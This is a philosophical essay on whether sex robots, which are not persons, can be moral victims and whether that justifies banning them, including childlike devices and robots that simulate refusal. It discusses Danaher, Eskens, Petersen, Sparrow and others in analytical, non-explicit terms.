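# Can non-persons be moral victims, and what follows for banning sex robots?

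## What sex robots are and what it means to be a moral victim

A sex robot is a humanlike device, made or used for sexual stimulation, that can move and has some artificial intelligence. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about whether states should restrict sex robots. Much of the argument concerns childlike devices, meaning sex dolls or sex robots that resemble a child. UK prosecutors have already brought cases against people who imported childlike dolls.

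Laws against sexual violence exist primarily to protect the people who suffer it. On the usual view, a robot is a manufactured object that suffers nothing, and the worst its owner can do is damage his own property. If using a robot harms nobody, a ban needs some other justification. In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse* (2014), the legal scholar John Danaher asked whether the criminal law should cover robots that replicate rape or child abuse, even assuming that no person is harmed. He tentatively answered yes, on the premises that the law may properly regulate some wrongful conduct that harms no one else and that these uses of a robot are wrongful in that way. He did not claim that his case was conclusive, and both premises are open to challenge. Stating the problem clearly requires knowing what the devices are and what it would take for one of them to be a victim.

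### The devices

Danaher defines a sex robot as an artefact that people use for sexual stimulation and that has three properties: a humanoid form, the ability to move, and some degree of artificial intelligence. By artificial intelligence he means some ability to sense, process and respond to signals from its surroundings, and *Regulating Child Sex Robots* (Danaher 2019) accepts simple preprogrammed responses as enough. Most sex toys don't qualify because they copy a single body part. Ordinary sex dolls are humanoid but don't qualify because they neither move nor respond.

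All three properties come in degrees, so Danaher suggests picturing them as the dimensions of a space. A doll scores zero on movement and intelligence but may score very high on appearance. Adding a recorded voice or a simple response to touch moves it slightly closer to a robot. Danaher therefore treats dolls and robots as primitive and advanced versions of the same thing and discusses their regulation together, though he grants that a very humanlike robot may raise greater concerns than an inanimate doll. A law that covered robots but not dolls would need a dividing line, and wherever that line fell, it would separate two nearly identical products.

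Danaher includes a human form in his definition of a sex robot, though he concedes that it is not strictly necessary. He keeps it because the makers want to offer a substitute for a human partner, and most of the ethical worries come from that ambition. His 2014 argument sets aside robots shaped like animals or non-humanoid aliens, since his claims about the social meaning of humanlike features may not apply to them. He also says that the case for criminalisation becomes more persuasive as the robot becomes more humanlike. Business Insider's *We Were Promised Sex Robots by 2026. Where Are They?* (2026) reports brisk sales of elf and goblin dolls, which fit the definition less neatly because they are human in outline but not in much else.

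Some products on sale in 2026 meet Danaher's modest definition of a sex robot, though they are far from what most people imagine when they hear the word "robot". Devlin and Locatelli wrote in *Guys and Dolls* (2020) that nobody could yet buy a fully developed sex robot and that a handful of workshops were building prototypes. Since then, mainly the price and the quality of conversation have changed. Business Insider describes a Chinese model released in February 2026 for about $3,000, whereas American models of the 2010s typically started at around $7,000. The Chinese model can smile, speak, wave and turn its neck. The company's sales director said it cannot walk, chiefly because it is too heavy to do so safely, and put sales at about 21 a month. Neil McArthur, a philosopher who inspected the robots at the same trade fair in 2019 and 2024, told Business Insider that the technology "had gotten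 cheaper, but not better". A Berlin businessman who rents out rooms with dolls looked at the talking versions and found that their memory did not work properly and that deep conversation was impossible.

At the expensive end of the market, SEXTECHGUIDE's *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (2026), a trade press article from late October, describes a new generation of sex dolls with robotic heads that blink, pivot and move their lips when speaking. Twelve owners are testing them, and the expected price is between $21,000 and $24,000. The heads have no cameras yet, so the dolls cannot respond to the sight of their users. Most of this information comes from the company's president, who has a commercial interest in the product, though her claims about the hardware are modest.

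Sex robots are less advanced below the neck. One firm offers motorised legs on two of its models, but they work only while plugged in, and walking is still in development (SEXTECHGUIDE, *Evas Doll Gives Its Sex Dolls Voice-Controlled Robot Legs*, 2026). Another firm has announced a robot for 2027, but such announcements are poor evidence of what people can buy. That robot will not walk either, and its pre-order button did not work in September (SEXTECHGUIDE, *Somnia Lab Sex Robot Model L*, 2026).

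Researchers who ask which AI systems might one day have minds take a similar view of current sex robots. According to *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), these robots can hold rudimentary conversations but lack the emotional sophistication, physical ability and consistent behaviour that a mindlike artificial lover would need.

The part of a sex robot that talks and the part that looks human are increasingly separate, which complicates the question of victims. The new American model shares its memory between the doll and a phone app, and the company's president says that customers will be able to load a chatbot companion they already have into the doll. One man whom Business Insider interviewed owns three identical dolls and gives them all a single voice through a chatbot on his laptop. Asking whether "the robot" could be harmed might therefore mean asking about the silicone body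 or the program, and damage to the body need not affect the program. If either had interests, the program would seem the more likely candidate, and a law about dolls would not change its situation.

### Persons, patients and victims

In philosophy, a person is a being with the capacities, such as self-awareness and reasoning, that philosophers usually take to give full moral standing. An ordinary adult is the standard example, but something non-human could in principle qualify, because "person" here does not mean "human being". Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that philosophers typically tie personhood to free will and consciousness, and usually suppose that personhood makes a being responsible for its actions.

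A moral agent has duties, while a moral patient is a being that people can wrong for its own sake, whether or not it is a person. Müller says that agents have responsibilities and that patients have rights because harm to them matters. His example of a patient is a simple animal that can feel pain but cannot make justified choices. A dog has no duties, yet most people think that kicking it for fun wrongs the dog as well as upsetting its owner.

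The usual explanation is that the dog counts because it is sentient, meaning it can have experiences that feel good or bad. A cat that yelps when someone treads on its tail is having a bad experience. A smoke alarm also makes a loud noise when someone burns the toast, but as far as anyone can tell, it experiences nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether something must be sentient to be a moral patient.

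A moral victim is a moral patient that an act harms or wrongs. Harming a being means making things go worse for it, while wronging it means treating it in a way that it has a claim against. A careful driver who hits a dog that bolts from behind a parked van harms the dog but does not wrong it. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary, and never mentions it or acts on it, wrongs the friend, although her life may go no worse. Showing that a robot feels no pain therefore only partly settles whether it can be a moral victim, because a defender of its standing might still say that it has claims that do not depend on pain. That position is harder to defend and would require an account of where the claims come from.

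There is a gap in the usual reasoning about whether sex robots can be moral victims. Danaher says that the robots he has in mind "do not meet the criteria for legal or moral personhood", and he goes on to assume that their users cannot morally harm them. Shortly afterwards he says that the same robots have no moral status and therefore cannot be moral victims. A thing with no moral status cannot be a victim by definition, but a thing that is merely not a person might still be one, as a dog can. To get from "not a person" to "not a victim", the argument needs the further premise that the robot also lacks whatever makes some non-persons matter.

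This gap barely weakens Danaher's own argument. He does not rule out that robots could one day have moral status, and he thinks the case for criminalisation would be much more straightforward if they did. He sets that possibility aside to examine the difficult case, and he is free to stipulate a robot with no moral status of any kind. The gap matters more for anyone who treats the absence of personhood as proof that nothing done to a robot, now or later, could count against the person who does it. The missing premise, that the robot has no moral status of any kind, seems true of the devices on sale in 2026. A heavy doll with a moving face and a patchy memory gives us no particular reason to suspect that it feels anything. Some users sense a presence in it, but this is weak evidence because, as Müller observes, people very easily attribute mental properties to objects and empathise with them,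 especially when the objects look alive.

Consent raises a similar problem. If a robot is not an agent, it cannot consent, so every sexual use of a robot is trivially non-consensual. One could equally say that "non-consensual" does not apply to an artefact. Danaher avoids both conclusions by reserving the term "robotic rape" for cases where the robot imitates a refusal, for instance by clearly saying "no" or forcibly resisting, and the user carries on. His definition of robotic child sexual abuse covers sexual activity with a robot that looks and acts like a child, whatever signals the robot gives. Both labels describe what the act represents and do not imply that the robot has been raped or abused.

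### What a law could do, and to whom

Danaher sets out five attitudes that a state could take toward sex robots, with matching legal tools. People who discuss these devices often speak as though the only options were to ban them or leave them alone.

| Attitude | What the state does | Typical tools |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Encourages the making, sale and use of the devices | Tax breaks or other payments to makers and distributors |
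| Laissez-faire | Permits them without special rules | General law only, such as product liability and health and safety |
| Experimental | Tolerates them with caution, because the right attitude is unclear | Licences and a limited rollout |
| Disincentive | Permits them but discourages them, as many states do with smoking | Taxes, packaging rules, financial penalties |
| Restrictive | Tries to stop their making, sale and use | Fines, prison, entry on a register of sexual offenders |

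Attitudes further down the table generally involve stronger moral disapproval. The exception is the libertarian, who may find the devices repugnant and still oppose legal intervention. An earlier version of the scale, which Danaher wrote with Brian Earp and Anders Sandberg, had only laissez-faire, regulation and prohibition. The experimental attitude is perhaps the most useful addition, because it covers people who want to find out how the devices affect their users before deciding. In 2019, Danaher asked whether this attitude could ever be appropriate for childlike devices, given a suggestion by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that they might reduce offences against children. Danaher concluded that it probably could not, and urged the utmost caution.

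Restrictive regulation also has to be aimed at somebody. Danaher names users, manufacturers and the intermediaries who distribute or retail the goods. It helps to go further and separate the acts themselves, since a legislature can forbid any of them without the others:

- A ban on making the devices reaches factories inside the country and no others. It would also have trouble with hobbyists, because users could share designs and assemble a robot from parts sold for legitimate purposes, a possibility that Danaher raised in 2014.
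- A ban on selling them reaches shops and distributors, and leaves existing owners in peace.
- A ban on importing them tends to fall on the buyer. The British prosecutors went after customers, Danaher presumes, because the makers and distributors were in other countries.
- A ban on owning them covers devices already in people's homes, including any that the owner bought lawfully or has never used.
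- A ban on using them addresses the sexual act directly. It is also the hardest to enforce without searching bedrooms.

An argument that supports one of these bans may give little support to another. If the problem is what users do with sex robots, the natural target is use, and a ban on sale is only a convenient way to prevent it. If the problem is the open marketing of a humanlike body as merchandise, a ban on sale and advertising would address it, and a device that someone built at home and showed to no one would hardly be a concern. Bans can also differ in scope, covering every sex robot, only those that simulate refusal, or only childlike devices. Danaher's 2014 argument does not extend to sex robots in general.

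### Four questions to keep apart

Whether the robot is a victim depends on what it is, and in particular on whether it is a moral patient. The user's motives and the effects on society are irrelevant to this question.

Whether the act is wrong anyway depends on the user's conduct: what he chooses to enact and what it expresses. To isolate this question, Danaher imagines a "purely robotic" act, one that makes its perpetrator neither more nor less likely to do the same to a human being. No real act may be quite like that, but the example is useful because anyone who still objects to it must object to something other than its consequences for other people.

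Third-party harm is harm that the use or sale of a sex robot causes to people other than the user. Whether sex robots cause such harm is largely an empirical question. Using one might encourage offences against human beings or discourage them.

The welfare loss from prohibition is the well-being that people lose because a law bans a device, after allowing for whatever they would turn to instead. The loss could be small for a product that sells in the dozens and larger for one that many lonely people come to rely on. Someone might think that using the robot is wrong, even though the robot is no victim, and still oppose a ban because enforcing it would mean policing private life. It is also possible to see nothing wrong in the act but favour a ban because there is some chance of harm to others and hardly anyone would miss the device.

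## Whether beings that are not persons can be harmed

Danaher moves from the claim that robots are not persons to the claim that nobody can morally harm them. This step assumes that only persons can suffer moral harm, which few philosophers would accept. A newborn cannot reason or plan and probably has no idea of itself as someone who existed yesterday, so by a demanding standard it is not yet a person. Yet a nurse who carelessly scalds a newborn has harmed the newborn, as well as upsetting its parents. Animals can also be harmed without being persons. Danaher himself observes, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, that moral philosophers widely accept that animals have some moral status and that many legal systems respect the idea.

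Philosophers have proposed several criteria for whether something can be harmed, hoping to identify what infants and dogs have that robots lack. The choice of criterion hardly matters for the devices now on sale, which seem to fail all of them except perhaps one, but it would matter a good deal for a robot that could feel.

### Who can be a victim

Immanuel Kant divided the world into persons and things. Persons have reason, and others must treat them as ends in themselves, whereas things have value only as means. He counted animals as things but still condemned cruelty to them, because he thought it blunted people's sympathy and made them treat one another worse. On that view, cruelty to a dog is wrong even though the dog is not its victim, and one could try a similar argument about robots.

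Mary Anne Warren, writing about abortion in 1973, gave a more exact test. She listed five traits central to personhood: consciousness (especially the ability to feel pain), reasoning, self-motivated activity, the ability to communicate, and self-awareness. A being need not have all five, but one with none of them is certainly not a person. Warren accepted that newborns fail this test. She explained the wrongness of killing them largely through other people, many of whom care about infants and would gladly raise them. This seems mistaken, because it treats those people as the victims rather than the infant. In later work Warren stopped looking for a single criterion and counted sentience and relationships as well.

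A defender of the personhood view can still count infants as possible victims by appealing to what they will become or to the kind of being they are. Kant himself called a newborn a person. Neither argument covers dogs, and neither gives much support for including robots, which will not grow into reasoning adults.

Peter Singer starts from suffering instead. Kicking a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, because it has none, but a mouse has an interest in not being kicked because it will suffer. For Singer, any being that can suffer or enjoy things has interests, and equal interests deserve equal weight whoever has them. In *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) reviewed 294 articles, books and other items on whether artificial beings could matter morally. Sentience or consciousness also seemed to be the criterion these writers used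 most often, although some preferred autonomy, rationality or virtue.

Tom Regan proposed a richer condition, being the subject of a life. Such a being has beliefs, desires, a memory, some sense of its own future, and a welfare that matters to it regardless of its use to others. His clear cases were normal mammals aged one or older. Regan treated the condition as sufficient but not necessary, so it does not exclude newborns, and he was willing to give them the benefit of the doubt.

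Joel Feinberg argued that only a being with interests could have rights. He thought interests grow out of wants, aims and strivings. A famous building has none of these, so people who protect it do so for the sake of those who value it. Harming someone, in Feinberg's sense, means wrongfully setting back one of their interests.

David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh reject the search for a property that qualifies a being for moral consideration. On their relational view, moral consideration depends on how a being "is treated in actual social situations and circumstances", as Gunkel puts it in a passage that Harris and Anthis quote. This is the only account on which today's sex robots, or even dolls, might already count. Some owners name their dolls and talk to them, while others may keep an identical model in a cupboard. The two identical dolls would then differ in moral status, and a legislator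 would struggle to write a rule based on that difference.

A more serious reason for doubt is that slave societies treated human beings as property. If how a being is treated determines its moral status, it is hard to explain what those societies got wrong. A defender of the view could answer that relations can be good or bad. But judging them seems to require a standard from outside the relation, and the obvious candidate is the other party's capacity to suffer.

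The table applies each account to seven cases, asking whether the being could be a moral victim.

| Being | Personhood | Sentience | Subject of a life | Interests | Relational view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn infant | Not on a strict test | Yes | Benefit of the doubt | Yes | Yes |
| Dog | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually, as a companion |
| Corpse | No | No | No | No, but perhaps the person who died | Depends on how people treat it |
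| Doll | No | No | No | No | Depends on how people treat it |
| Present sex robot | No | No | No | No | Depends on how people treat it |
| Sentient robot | Only if it also reasons and is self-aware | Yes | Only if it also has desires, memory and a sense of its future | Yes, if it wants anything | Depends on how people treat it |

The doll and the present robot get the same answer in every column, so the robot's moving neck and chatbot make no difference yet. The answers differ for the sentient robot. If it could feel pain and do little else, Singer would count it as a victim and Kant would not.

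### What it takes to harm something

In *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, Eskens (2017) uses a comparative account of harm, on which an act harms a being if the being would have been better off without the act. This explains why painlessly killing a healthy young dog harms it, since the dog loses the good years it would have had. It also explains why a vaccination does not harm the dog overall, although the needle hurts.

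The comparison only makes sense for something that can be well or badly off. Tearing a doll's skin makes it a worse doll, in the sense that a buyer would pay less for it, but makes nothing worse for the doll. Eskens holds that things can go better or worse for an entity only if it has some degree of consciousness and qualitative experiences, meaning experiences that feel like something to the one who has them. The robots she considers have neither, so in her view nobody can harm them.

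An experiential account of harm can be stricter than this and require that the harm affect what the victim feels. On the strict account, a colleague who takes credit for a woman's work has not harmed her if she never finds out and her career goes on as before. Eskens's requirement allows that he has harmed her, because she is conscious and may care about her reputation whether or not she learns what happened to it.

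Feinberg applied the looser idea even to the dead. A corpse has no interests, but he thought that events after a person's death could set back the interests she had while alive. If a son promises his dying mother to look after her papers and burns them after her death, the victim on his view would be the mother as she was when alive. Critics ask when this harm would occur, since the son had done nothing before her death and there was nobody to harm afterwards. A robot with a dead woman's face would raise the same question, and the possible victim would be the woman, not the robot.

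The choice between these accounts makes no difference to a doll, but it could make a large difference to a sentient robot. Danaher suggests that if robots deserved the consideration we owe to animals, we might have a duty not to damage them, erase their memories or switch them off without an overriding reason. Erasing a robot's memory could be painless, and on the strict experiential account it would then harm nobody. On the comparative account, it might still be a grave harm if the robot would otherwise have gone on enjoying its life.

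### Consent

Eskens applies these ideas to a puzzle about consent. Nearly everyone accepts that sex is permissible only with valid consent, which requires a person to know the relevant facts, agree without coercion, and be able to weigh the consequences. Animals, children and unconscious people cannot meet these conditions, which is supposed to be why sex with them is wrong. But robots cannot meet the conditions either, so the principle seems to forbid all sex with robots. Eskens suspects many people would find that hard to believe.

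Programming the robot to agree does not solve the problem, because a "yes" from something that cannot understand the question has no moral force. A programmed struggle has none either. Anyone who wants to keep the principle has to find a difference between robots and the other cases that explains why consent matters for some and not for others.

The fact that robots are artificial is not enough to show that sex with them requires no consent. If only humans had to consent, sex with animals would be permissible, which is a bad result. If only organic beings had to consent, a woman's refusal would count for less with each artificial body part she received. Being alive cannot be the difference either, since plants are alive and people do not seek their consent.

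Eskens agrees that sex without consent does not harm robots, but she rejects the view that it is wrong with people and animals because it harms them. She describes an assault on an unconscious victim that leaves no trace and that the victim never discovers. On her reading, the victim ends up no worse off, yet the act is seriously wrong. One could object that the assault did harm the victim, because her life now contains a violation even though she never felt it. To rule this out, Eskens needs something close to the strict experiential account. Robots are unharmed on either view, because a being that never feels anything has no life that such an event could make worse.

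She also considers the idea that robots are further from being able to consent than any human or animal, but consent does not come in degrees. One person with a severe cognitive disability may be slightly closer to being able to consent than another, but sex with that person is no less wrong.

Her own answer is that we need consent only from beings with moral status, meaning those that matter for their own sake. The accounts she draws on tie moral status to sentience, and some philosophers add sapience, which here covers self-awareness, moral understanding and an orientation toward the future. A robot with neither has no moral status, so nobody needs its consent.

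This seems right about present robots, but it doesn't fully explain why sex requires consent. People wash dogs and vaccinate infants without their consent, and nobody thinks this is wrong, although both have moral status. The explanation must also involve something else, presumably about the body and what it means to use another being in this way. Moral status only determines who can have a claim not to be used without consent. That is enough to settle the case of the doll, because a being without moral status has no claims about its body or anything else.

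Someone who rejects the usual theories of moral status can also resist Eskens's last step. In *On Empathy and Alterity*, Fox (2018) asks whether people can abuse sex robots and uses the question to look beyond accounts of moral status derived from Kant. If relationships could give a robot moral status, it might have that status despite lacking inner experience. This reply has the same problems as the relational view, including the case of the two identical dolls with different moral standing.

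### Persons designed to serve

Petersen (2016), in *Is it good for them too?*, argues that designing a robot for sex need not make it a victim, even if the robot is intelligent enough to consent. He thinks it makes little sense to ask whether current models are victims, because people can't wrong them any more than they can wrong a toaster. He imagines robots with real feelings and goals and with moral standing equal to ours. He asks only whether being such a robot would be bad for the robot. Making one might still be wrong because of its effects on other people.

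Petersen warns against picturing a sex robot as a human being whom others have forced into sex work since childhood, because a robot's needs could be quite different. Just as cats enjoy catnip and people don't, a robot could be designed to take intense pleasure in sex. Pleasure may not be enough for a good life, since a heroin addict with a steady supply has plenty of it but may want, deep down, to do something else. The robot, however, need not want anything else. Designing it this way would not be brainwashing, which frustrates desires that someone already has, because the robot would have had no earlier desires. If a good life must also exercise the intellect, the robot could study psychology or write erotic poetry.

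Mark Walker, whom Petersen quotes, objects that a happy being can still lack freedom. Walker imagines a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, designed to want to care for two particular children. He thinks its makers have enslaved it to that desire and denied it the chance to choose its own life. Petersen agrees that a legally owned robot would be a slave, but he cannot find a relevant difference between an unowned robot and us. Evolution gave human beings strong desires for food and sex that they did not choose, and some people resist them, as celibate priests do. A robot with cravings no stronger than those, and with the same ability to reflect and refuse, would seem just as free.

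This comparison overlooks that a manufacturer, unlike evolution, would deliberately install the desire from which it profits. If a man could shape a woman's wishes before her birth so that she would want whatever suited him, the fact that she didn't choose her appetite for food either would do little to justify what he did. Petersen sees part of the problem, since he finds it "at least a bit shady" to design a robot that desires only one particular person.

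Petersen's condition about ownership also makes his argument very different from the present market, where every sex robot is somebody's property. He suggests that customers might pay for a robot's creation without owning it, much as people pay hospitals when they have children. Alternatively, the robot could owe the cost of its own manufacture, though he concedes that indentured servitude can gradually become ownership.

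Another objection is that the maker could have given the robot a better life, say as a philosopher. Petersen replies that a robot with fundamentally different desires would have been a different robot. He argues that the only alternative for this one was never to exist, so if its life is worth living, its maker has not left it worse off. Walker calls this kind of reply "somewhat desperate" and compares it to offering someone a choice between one punch and two without checking whether no punch was possible. Petersen says a life worth living is more like a kiss than a punch. He adds that a rule against creating anything less than the best possible life would forbid nearly everyone from having children.

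Petersen's reply is strong if harming a being means making it worse off than it would otherwise have been. But Eskens's case of an unconscious victim suggests that a being can be wronged without being made worse off. The robot might accept that it had gained by existing and still object to its maker's reasons for giving it the desires it has.

Petersen admits that his reasoning would equally permit engineering human beings for sex work, and that he has some intuitive reservations about it. If enough reasonable people still disagreed with him after calm reflection, he would err on the side of caution, because missing out on some happy robots would be a much smaller loss than creating a population of slaves by mistake.

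Making the robot less intelligent would not avoid these difficulties. Petersen mentions a possible robot with the mind of a dog, affectionate and expressive but without language, which might provide enough intimacy to satisfy buyers. On Eskens's view, this robot would be worse than either extreme, and adding sentience without understanding would make a permissible product impermissible. The robot would have moral status because it could feel, but it could never give valid consent, so sex with it would be wrong however eager it seemed.

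### A robot that nobody can tell from a human

So far we have been able to stipulate what a robot feels. In real life, people would have to work it out, and the hardest case is a robot that looks and acts exactly like a human.

Danaher considers a user who mistakes a robot for a human being who is refusing him, either because the robot is so realistic or because he is so unobservant. Danaher compares him to the defendant in the English case R v Shivpuri, who was convicted of an attempted drugs offence for carrying harmless vegetable matter that he believed was an illegal drug. Danaher thinks that punishing the mistaken user would be justified too, because he is trying to do something that is already a crime. The user's belief does not make the robot a victim. Conversely, if a man assaults a woman he believes is a robot, she is still a victim.

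Danaher argues that if a robot consistently behaves in roughly the same way as a being that we agree has moral status, we should give the robot the same status. He calls this theory ethical behaviourism. It allows that minds may be more than behaviour and that sentience may be what ultimately matters, but it treats behaviour as sufficient evidence of sentience. We cannot directly observe anyone else's experience, so we rely on what they do, and Danaher thinks consistency requires us to judge machines by the same standard.

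Danaher tests the idea on the philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that looks and acts like a human but has no experiences. He would treat it exactly like a human, since nobody could have evidence that would outweigh its behaviour. He also asks readers to imagine learning that their loving spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to withdraw the spouse's moral status for that reason, and concludes that the material a being is made of cannot be decisive.

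Ethical behaviourism causes trouble for Danaher's own 2014 argument, which relies on the robot having no moral status and grows more persuasive as the robot becomes more humanlike. If the theory is true, a more humanlike robot also makes it less safe to assume that there is no victim. A robot that refused, struggled and remembered its treatment as consistently as a human would have a good claim to be a victim.

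Smids (2020), in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism*, agrees that behaviour is evidence but denies that it should be the only evidence. When a beaten dog cries out, shrinks away and later avoids the man who beat it, we infer that it feels pain because pain best explains all this. Smids thinks that we should also look for the best explanation of a robot's behaviour. We must then consider how the robot came to behave as it does, because a designer may have wanted it to seem hurt.

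Smids also shows that resemblance alone is a poor guide to moral status. He imagines a robot animal that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it and wags its tail like a dog. It does not resemble any real creature closely enough to inherit that creature's status. Yet if a robot dog with the same processing capacities were sentient, this robot would be sentient too. He thinks ordinary practice does not support judging status by behaviour alone either. People respond warmly to robot pets, but when asked, most know that the pets lack the feelings people project onto them.

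Michael Hauskeller argued that as long as we can explain a robot's behaviour by its programming, we have no good reason to think that it expresses anything. Danaher replies that evolution and upbringing shape human behaviour too, and that a genetically engineered baby would have the same moral status as any other. This is only a partial answer, because it shows that a designed being can have moral status but not that we can ignore the design when we interpret its behaviour. A manufacturer gives a sex robot the sounds of pleasure because customers will pay for them, so the robot would make those sounds whether or not it felt anything, which makes them weak evidence of feeling.

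The two positions may be closer than they look. Danaher counts brain activity as behaviour because instruments can record it. By that reasoning, activity in a robot's processor should count too. An engineer who looked inside a current model might find little more than a sensor that triggers playback of a recording.

*Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* treats ethical behaviourism and the relational view as the most promising forms of what it calls minimalism. They are attractive because they would let people settle a robot's moral status without first solving the problem of consciousness. The risk is that a company could then give its product moral status by making its behaviour more convincing.

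### Acting on a small chance of sentience

Nobody can prove that a given machine feels nothing, so some uncertainty will remain even about a crude robot. With current sex robots, most of this uncertainty concerns the chatbot that supplies the voice, and it would be just as great if the owner used the same chatbot on a phone. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) describes sentient machines and conscious algorithms as speculative at present, which is consistent with the low estimate for current sex robots in the 2026 study of digital minds mentioned earlier. Harris and Anthis, however, found widespread agreement that some artificial beings could warrant moral consideration in the future, if they do not already. That agreement may partly reflect which papers they reviewed, since their search terms included "robot rights" and "suffering subroutines", and people who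 dismiss the idea seldom write papers about it.

A small chance of harming someone can still be a reason to act. A driver who thinks a shape in the road is almost certainly a sack, but might be a sleeping dog, should slow down, though she need not close the road. How much caution is reasonable depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how burdensome the precaution is. The same reasoning supports starting with the least burdensome measures for robots. For example, developers could avoid building systems that might suffer when they simulate distress, and could look for signs of sentience before selling a much more capable model.

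The chance that a being is sentient has to rest on some evidence, however. Danaher points out that if a being could be sentient without any outward sign, nothing could ever confirm or rule out its sentience, and the same doubt would apply to toasters. Smids adds that mistakes in either direction can do harm. People who show too little concern could abuse a being that matters, while those who show too much could spend time and money on a machine instead of on human beings, or even risk their lives to save a robot that felt nothing.

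The possibility that sex robots could be sentient also gives only weak support to banning them. A ban usually protects those who would otherwise be hurt, but a successful ban on making sentient robots would prevent them from existing. That would protect them only if their lives would have been bad, and Petersen argues that they might be good. Rules against cruelty or ownership would more directly address concerns about how owners would treat them. A temporary halt would make more sense if a maker could not tell whether its next model would suffer.

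Some critics think the attention to machines' moral status is misplaced. Karthikeyan and Boudourides use the term "algorithmic blind spot" for a pattern in AI ethics of showing moral concern for hypothetical machines while treating documented harms to people as technical defects. Their examples include a criminal risk-assessment tool that disproportionately classified Black defendants as high risk, and an Amazon recruiting program that marked down applicants from women's colleges. They object to giving research on machines' moral status priority over people whom existing systems already harm, not to the research itself.

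In 2017 Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia. Danaher reports that the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson found this insulting because the government did not recognise the full rights of many human beings, particularly women and migrant workers. A debate about sex robots that focused on the robots' supposed feelings and said little about women or children would deserve the same criticism.

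But the charge is about how people should divide their attention, so it cannot show that a robot is not a victim. Concern for one group also does not always come at the expense of another, and Karthikeyan and Boudourides themselves say they do not assume a fixed quantity of concern. For the robots on sale in 2026, both considerations favor concern for people, since the robots are very unlikely to be victims and the people around them certainly can be.

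## Whether an act can be wrong when the robot is not harmed

Suppose a robot feels nothing and using it makes its owner neither more nor less likely to hurt anyone. To rule out any effect on other people, Mulert (2026) imagines a man who lives and dies alone on a desert island with a robot that simulates a rape victim. She expects many readers to think he is still doing something wrong. If they are right, the act must be wrong in itself or because of what it expresses about him and about other people.

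Danaher grants that childlike devices revolt most people, but he doubts that offensiveness is a moral reason to restrict anything, since homosexuality and racial equality have offended plenty of people too. Philosophers have therefore looked for something that would make the act wrong even if it offended nobody. Their arguments apply to different kinds of robot, and few apply to the ordinary adult robot, meaning one that imitates an adult, never simulates refusal and does not copy a real person.

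### Danaher's argument from character

Danaher starts from video games. Players kill thousands of computer-generated characters, and hardly anyone thinks worse of them for it. Yet people were outraged by *Custer's Revenge* (1982), in which the player's task is to rape a Native American woman, and by *RapeLay* (2006), in which the player stalks and rapes a mother and her two daughters. The philosopher Stephanie Patridge explains the difference by saying that some images have an "incorrigible social meaning", which a person cannot reasonably deny or disown. For example, a cartoon that draws a black man as an ape is racist, even if someone who laughs at it insists that he just finds apes funny.

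Applied to robots, the argument has six steps:

1. If an image has a social meaning that nobody can reasonably deny, there are limits to how a morally sensitive person can respond to it.
2. Representations of rape and of child sexual abuse have such a meaning.
3. Someone who enjoys these representations goes beyond those limits. Either he wants the real thing, or he is insensitive to what the representation means.
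4. Unless he has some special excuse, either attitude is a defect of character.
5. A robot puts less distance between the user and the represented act than a game does, so the inference from enjoyment to character is stronger.
6. Therefore, someone who enjoys robotic rape or robotic child sexual abuse shows a defective character, even if the act affects nobody else.

Patridge allows for exceptions, such as a black artist who uses racist imagery to draw attention to racism. Danaher thinks a user could hardly claim a similar exception, because users seek out the robot for what it imitates. He also accepts that some people may be blameless for their insensitivity, but he would judge their excuses case by case, as courts already do.

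In support of the fifth step, Danaher points out that a player acts through a figure on a screen, whereas the user of a robot acts with his own body. He also cites an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues, who asked people to smash a fake baby's head against a table or to hit someone's knee with a fake hammer. The participants found this very difficult, although they knew it would do no damage. Danaher infers that anyone who enjoys robotic rape must either lack this resistance or have worked to overcome it. But overcoming it isn't always a bad sign. A nursing student may have to get over her reluctance to push a needle into a lifelike dummy, and nobody thinks worse of her for it. The robot's user seems different because he overcomes his reluctance for pleasure, and the pleasure comes from what makes other people recoil.

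An act can also reveal a bad character without being wrong. A man who tells his doctor that he fantasises about rape reveals the same defect as the robot's user, but he is probably right to tell her. Danaher moves between saying that the user's act expresses a defective character and saying that it harms his character, but an act can express a defect without causing or worsening it. To conclude that the act is wrong, Danaher needs to add either that indulging the attitude makes it worse or that acting it out for pleasure is bad in itself. Both claims are plausible, though the first is partly empirical.

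The argument covers robots that signal refusal and robots that resemble children. Danaher considers extending it to every sex robot, on the grounds that sex with a robot reduces a sexual partner to an object. He declines for two reasons. A person may consent to being treated as an object, so treating her as one is not always wrong. A robot also really is an object, so using it as one seems no worse than using a hammer. He concedes that robots may blur the line between objects and agents, but he is much less worried about a robot that imitates a loving relationship. This doesn't quite answer critics of objectification, who are usually worried about what a woman-shaped product implies about women. Danaher can't easily dismiss that worry, because his own argument relies on social meaning.

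### What the robot represents

Sparrow (2017), in *Robots, rape, and representation*, mainly asks whether it is wrong to design such robots. He says that, strictly speaking, nobody has sex with a robot, because sex requires someone else. The user is masturbating with a machine, but unlike ordinary masturbation, the act has a content that other people can interpret. If a robot looks like a woman, struggles, and shouts that the user is raping her, Sparrow argues that the performance can only represent the rape of a woman, not just the use of a machine, because it is impossible to rape a machine. He thinks that enjoying the performance endorses rape, much as an advertisement endorses a product even if sales never rise.

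He argues that the community, not the user, settles what an act represents. Some owners say they desire a woman-shaped robot because it is a robot, and he accepts that they may be sincere. But their sincerity doesn't change what the act represents, just as a speaker can't change what a word means by privately deciding to use it differently. As long as these owners remain a small minority, what they do will still represent sex with a woman.

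A robot that gives no sign of agreement or refusal is harder to interpret. One could say that it stands for a woman who has not consented, so sex with it represents rape. Sparrow thinks that a fully informed observer would reach this conclusion, but he suspects that most people in Australia, North America and the UK would not. He also considers the suggestion that silence counts as refusal only when the robot can say yes. Onlookers would then have to examine the robot's processor to find out what the act represented, and manufacturers would have a reason to leave "yes" out of the robot's vocabulary.

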